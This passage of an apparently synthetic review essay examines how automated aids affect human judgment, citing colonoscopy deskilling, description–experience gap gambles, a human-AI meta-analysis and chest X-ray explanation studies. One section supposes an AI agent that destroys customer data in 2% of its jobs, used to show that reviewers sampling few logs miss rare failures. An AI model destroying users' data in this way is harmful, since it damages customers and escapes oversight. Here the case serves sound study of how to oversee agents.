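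In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe the study as a source of hypotheses and call for trials to find out whether the effect is real. They also point out that when a trial compares colonoscopies with and without AI, the same doctors may perform both. If using AI has made those doctors worse without it, the trial will exaggerate AI's benefit. The same would apply to MASAI if its radiologists read mammograms for both groups.

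The size of this problem affects when a clinic should use the tool. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 8.1 points. Suppose the 6-point loss without AI is also real, and a clinic has the tool on for a share a of its examinations. If the trials measured the gain against doctors at their original level of skill, the clinic finds more adenomas than before it had the tool when

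8.1 × a > 6.0 × (1 − a), so a > 0.43

If the trials measured it against doctors who had already lost the 6 points, the true gain over the original level is only 2.1 points, and the condition becomes

2.1 × a > 6.0 × (1 − a), so a > 0.74

The figures come from different clinics and are only illustrative. Under either assumption, buying the tool benefits a clinic that uses it for nearly every patient, but may leave a clinic that uses it only occasionally worse off.

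Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of work with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. Such periods could also settle the question of cause if some centres introduced the tool now and others a few months later, in random order, and all kept regular days without AI throughout. Researchers could then compare unaided detection in the same season between doctors who had been using AI and doctors who had not.

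## Images and displays compared with text and numbers

No published experiment appears to test directly whether the kind of material changes the effect of automated evidence gathering. Such an experiment would need four groups: people who search through images themselves, people who receive images that a program has selected, and two matching groups who work with text or numbers. The ship task described earlier could supply the material, since a ship's track can appear as a moving dot or as a table of coordinates with nothing lost. The result of interest would be a difference between two differences, which statisticians call an interaction:

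interaction = (automated − manual) for displays − (automated − manual) for tables

If automation raised accuracy from 60% to 75% with the moving display and from 50% to 60% with the table, the interaction would be 5 points. An interaction takes many participants to measure, because the random errors of four averages add up. For an 80% chance of detecting one of 0.3 standard deviations, each group needs

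n ≈ (2.8 × 2 / 0.3)² ≈ 348

people, or about 1,400 in total. A simple comparison of two groups would need about 350 people to detect a difference of the same size. Difficulty would also have to match. People would probably find the table harder to read without help, which would leave more room for a program to improve their scores.

Psychologists have used gambles to test whether people act differently after reading a numerical summary than after seeing the cases behind it one at a time.

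### Reading the odds or sampling the outcomes

Suppose you can have 3 points for certain, or a gamble that pays 4 points with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. The gamble is worth slightly more on average:

0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.2

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave choices like this to 100 students in Israel. Half of the students read the odds. The others saw two buttons, and each click drew one outcome from the option behind the button. They could click as often as they liked before choosing an option for a real payoff. Four of the six choices set a gamble against a certain amount, with 25 students in each group:

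| Gamble | Certain alternative | Rare outcome of the gamble | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win 4 with probability 0.8 | Win 3 | Nothing | 36% | 88% |
| Win 32 with probability 0.1 | Win 3 | Win 32 | 48% | 20% |
| Lose 4 with probability 0.8 | Lose 3 | Nothing | 72% | 44% |
| Lose 32 with probability 0.1 | Lose 3 | Lose 32 | 36% | 72% |

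In every row, the students who sampled acted as if the rare outcome mattered less than it did to those who read the odds. This is called the description–experience gap. The last row is the most relevant to oversight, because the rare outcome is a costly failure. Twice as many students accepted that risk after sampling the outcomes as after reading the probability.

Both groups saw numbers, so the experiment does not compare images or displays with text or numbers. It also measured what people chose, not whether they had noticed the rare outcome.

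### How much of the gap is sampling error

The students clicked a median of 15 times, or about seven times on each button. Seven draws miss a one-in-ten outcome with probability

0.9^7 ≈ 0.48

In the gamble with a prize of 32, 18 of the 25 students who sampled never saw the prize, so they had no reason to prefer a button that had produced only zeros.

In small samples, people are also more likely to see a rare event too few times than too many, even though the average over everyone is correct. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times, a one-in-ten outcome should appear twice per person on average. About 392 of them will see it once or never, and only about 323 will see it three times or more.

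Fox and Hadar proposed in 2006 that sampling error explains the gap, according to *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013). On this view, people give proper weight to what they have seen, but their sample is unrepresentative. The results for the first gamble in the table fit this view well. Of the 25 students who sampled it, 24 drew the zero less than one time in five. The gamble therefore averaged more than 3.2 points in their draws, and 21 of them chose it.

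Barron and Ursino argue that sampling error is only part of the explanation. Another possible cause is recency, the tendency to give more weight to what one saw last. Hertwig and colleagues found that the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of choices and the first half 59%. A rare event is unlikely to be among the most recent draws, so recency would reduce its influence even in a large sample.

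*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The gap averaged 9.7 percentage points on a measure that counts choices for or against the rare outcome. It averaged 13.4 points on a measure based on prospect theory, in which people give small stated probabilities too much weight. The gap was about 20 points when one option was certain, as in the table above. When both options were risky, it nearly disappeared on the first measure and shrank on the second.

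When people in these experiments could stop sampling whenever they liked, they took a median of 20 draws, and in 36% of trials they missed at least one possible outcome. Wulff and colleagues concluded that small samples were the largest cause of the gap, but that some of it persisted when sampling error was almost eliminated. Fox and Hadar's explanation is therefore right about the main cause but incomplete.

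### Replacing cases with a statistic

Hertwig and colleagues suggest that the gap may contribute to disagreements between doctors and parents about vaccines. A parent reads that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after a certain vaccination. A doctor knows the same figure but has also vaccinated many children, usually without seeing a seizure. Two reviewers of an AI agent could disagree in the same way if one had read its failure rate and the other had spent months reading ordinary logs.

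Suppose the agent destroys a customer's data in 2% of its jobs. A reviewer who reads 20 logs has a chance of

0.98^20 ≈ 0.67

of seeing no such case. If ten reviewers each read 20 different logs, six or seven of them would probably find nothing, and a majority vote would clear the agent. If they pooled their counts, the chance that all 200 logs were free of the fault would be only about 2%. An automated count does this pooling for them, and does not forget the early cases.

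Such a count would help Ines much less, because she reads all 1,000 logs and should see about 20 of the failures. Sampling error will hardly affect her. Recency might affect her, but Wulff and colleagues found that it depended on people being free to stop sampling when they chose, and Ines has to read to the end.

A statistic also has disadvantages. Someone who reads that 2% of jobs go wrong may give that figure too much weight. This could be useful if the failure destroys data, but could waste effort if it only misspells a file name. People may also use numbers less well than experience. Hertwig and colleagues cite a 1993 study in which doctors used base rates properly when they had learned them from their own patients, but not when they had read them as numbers.

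The students who read the odds in the gamble experiments received a complete and accurate list of outcomes, an advantage that a summary would rarely have in oversight. Paul's summary can only count the kinds of failure that someone has thought to look for, so it may omit the one that matters. Reading a few randomly chosen logs alongside the statistic could show him failures that have no category yet. He would still learn from the statistic about rare failures that a few logs would probably miss.

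### Differences by type of data

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments in which people worked with AI, published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments produced 370 effect sizes, measured in standard deviations (Hedges' g). People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 on average, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23. Both results varied significantly with the type of data:

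| Data in the task | Effect sizes | Compared with people alone (95% interval) | Compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 164 | 0.84 (0.64 to 1.03) | 0.07 |
| Numbers | 24 | 0.84 (0.61 to 1.06) | −1.08 |
| Several types | 78 | 0.52 (0.27 to 0.77) | −0.55 |
| Text | 96 | 0.41 (0.22 to 0.60) | −0.17 |
| Video | 8 | 0.25 (0.05 to 0.45) | −0.03 |

The gain over people alone was larger with images than with text, and the two intervals do not overlap. The gain was as large with numbers as with images, and it was smallest with video, so this is not a general difference between perceptual and symbolic material. Averages weighted by the number of effect sizes are about 0.81 for images and video and 0.50 for text and numbers, but they differ mostly because few of the experiments used video or numbers.

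The quality of the AI could explain some of the variation. With numbers, people using AI did 1.08 worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, and 1.05 worse than the AI alone. The figures are so close that the AI must have been the stronger partner in nearly all of those experiments. Across all types of data, people gained 0.74 from an AI that was better than they were and 0.40 from one that was worse. The large gain with numbers may therefore come from unusually good AI systems. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed each factor separately, so their results can't show how much of the effect of data type would remain after accounting for the quality of the AI.

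The meta-analysis also has little bearing on evidence gathering. In most of the decision tasks, the AI made a complete decision and the person then made the final choice. The experiments compared people who had the AI's input with people who did not, rather than people who received selected evidence with people who searched for it. Tests for publication bias suggested that studies in which AI helped people were more likely to be published, which would inflate the gains in the third column.

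Vaccaro and colleagues describe a closer comparison by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), who used the same interface, pool of participants and AI accuracy for several tasks. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and in another they classified pictures of birds:

| | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

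The AI raised accuracy by 14 percentage points on the reviews, which were text, and by 9 points on the bird images, but it removed a larger share of people's errors on the birds (47%) than on the reviews (31%). Vaccaro and colleagues attribute the difference to skill, because people who are good at a task can also judge when to trust the AI, while people who can barely do it cannot. Participants were close to guessing on the reviews, so the comparison reflects how well people knew the subject as much as the difference between text and images.

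### Marks that people can check and sentences they can question

Automation could plausibly do more harm with text, because a summary that hides its source takes longer to check than a highlighted spot on a scan. But it could also do more harm with images, because a bright mark may draw the eye away from everything else, while a written claim may prompt the reader to ask whether it is true.

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) compared visual and written explanations of an AI's suggestions about chest X-rays. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students with some training in reading these X-rays. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, each with a suggestion from the AI, such as "pneumonia". The suggestions were right 70% of the time. A quarter came without an explanation, and another quarter came with a saliency map, which colours the parts of the image that most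 influenced the AI. The rest came with a written explanation, either alone or with a map.

The written explanations led to significant over-reliance on the AI. Adding a saliency map reduced it, and the combination was the most useful kind of explanation. This supports the view that people can check a mark more easily than a sentence. But the explanations also differed in content, since the text could give the location, size and severity of a finding, in language the model had learned from real radiology reports, while the map could only show an area. Participants may have trusted the text because it contained more detail or sounded like a colleague. No group worked without AI, so the experiment does not show whether any of the explanations left people better off than working alone.

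Checking at a glance has limits even with images. Kayser and colleagues found that when the AI's suggestion was wrong, factually correct explanations misled people into agreeing with it. A doctor may see that a highlighted patch is really there but still accept the wrong diagnosis for it. Patterns are even harder to check because one glance is not enough. In the ship task, participants could see the yellow highlight, but they had to compare many past movements to check it.

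For text, much depends on whether the reader receives the evidence or a conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several forms of AI help for people checking facts, and analysed the statements on which the AI was least certain. Showing people the evidence and search results without the AI's judgment was the only form that helped when that judgment was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Similarly, in Si and colleagues' experiment on claims, wrong explanations lowered accuracy but passages did not. One weakness of the 2025 study, which its discussion acknowledges, is that it sorted statements by whether the AI's final judgment was right, although the evidence shown could have been sound even when that judgment was wrong.

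A summary can let readers see its source, but they may not look. People who checked claims with both the passages and a wrong explanation did worse than those who had only the passages. Several developers who supervised coding agents said they skimmed summaries or looked only at the plan. These studies give little support to the idea that text encourages readers to check.

It is plausible that visual marks capture attention, but these studies don't test this directly. People supervising a web agent overlooked products it had not selected, which suggests that its clicks captured their attention. However, web pages mix text with images, and nobody compared the agent's clicks with a written recommendation. A direct test would highlight one target on a scan, name one in a written list, and measure how often people miss a second target in each.

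Separating an AI's advice by type of input does not seem to solve the problem either. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested this with an AI that used more than one type of input. Some participants saw only its overall advice, while others also saw its conclusion from each type. Appropriate reliance (following correct advice and overriding wrong advice) was 61.8% with overall advice alone and 63.1% with the separate conclusions. It rose to 66.9% when participants also received explanations. The improvement came from participants following correct advice more often, and they did not override wrong advice detectably more often.

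### Why separate studies cannot settle the question

It is tempting to compare an experiment on images with one on text and attribute the difference to the material. But the reliability of the aid can produce such a difference by itself. Suppose people are right 65% of the time without help, 85% of the time when an aid is right and 35% of the time when it is wrong, whatever the material. An image study uses an aid that is right 90% of the time, and a text study uses one that is right 60% of the time. Accuracy with the aid would be

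images: 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.80

text: 0.85 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.65

The aid would appear to add 15 points with images and nothing with text, although the material made no difference.

Similar results can also be misleading, because they don't show that format makes no difference. People were about equally poor at spotting the machine's mistakes in the ship task and in Si and colleagues' experiment on claims, but the ship task involved a pattern of movement, while the claims were single statements. If text makes errors easier to spot but the claims were harder to judge than the ships, the two effects could have cancelled out.

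The participants also differed in expertise. The readers in the Swedish breast-screening trial were radiologists, while the claim-checkers were online workers with no special knowledge of the subjects. An online worker might not recognise a tumour even if it were circled, and a radiologist might immediately notice a false sentence about a scan.

With enough studies, a statistical model could estimate the effects of material, task, expertise and reliability together. Vaccaro and colleagues suspected that such factors interact, but their 370 effect sizes came from too few studies to detect interactions.
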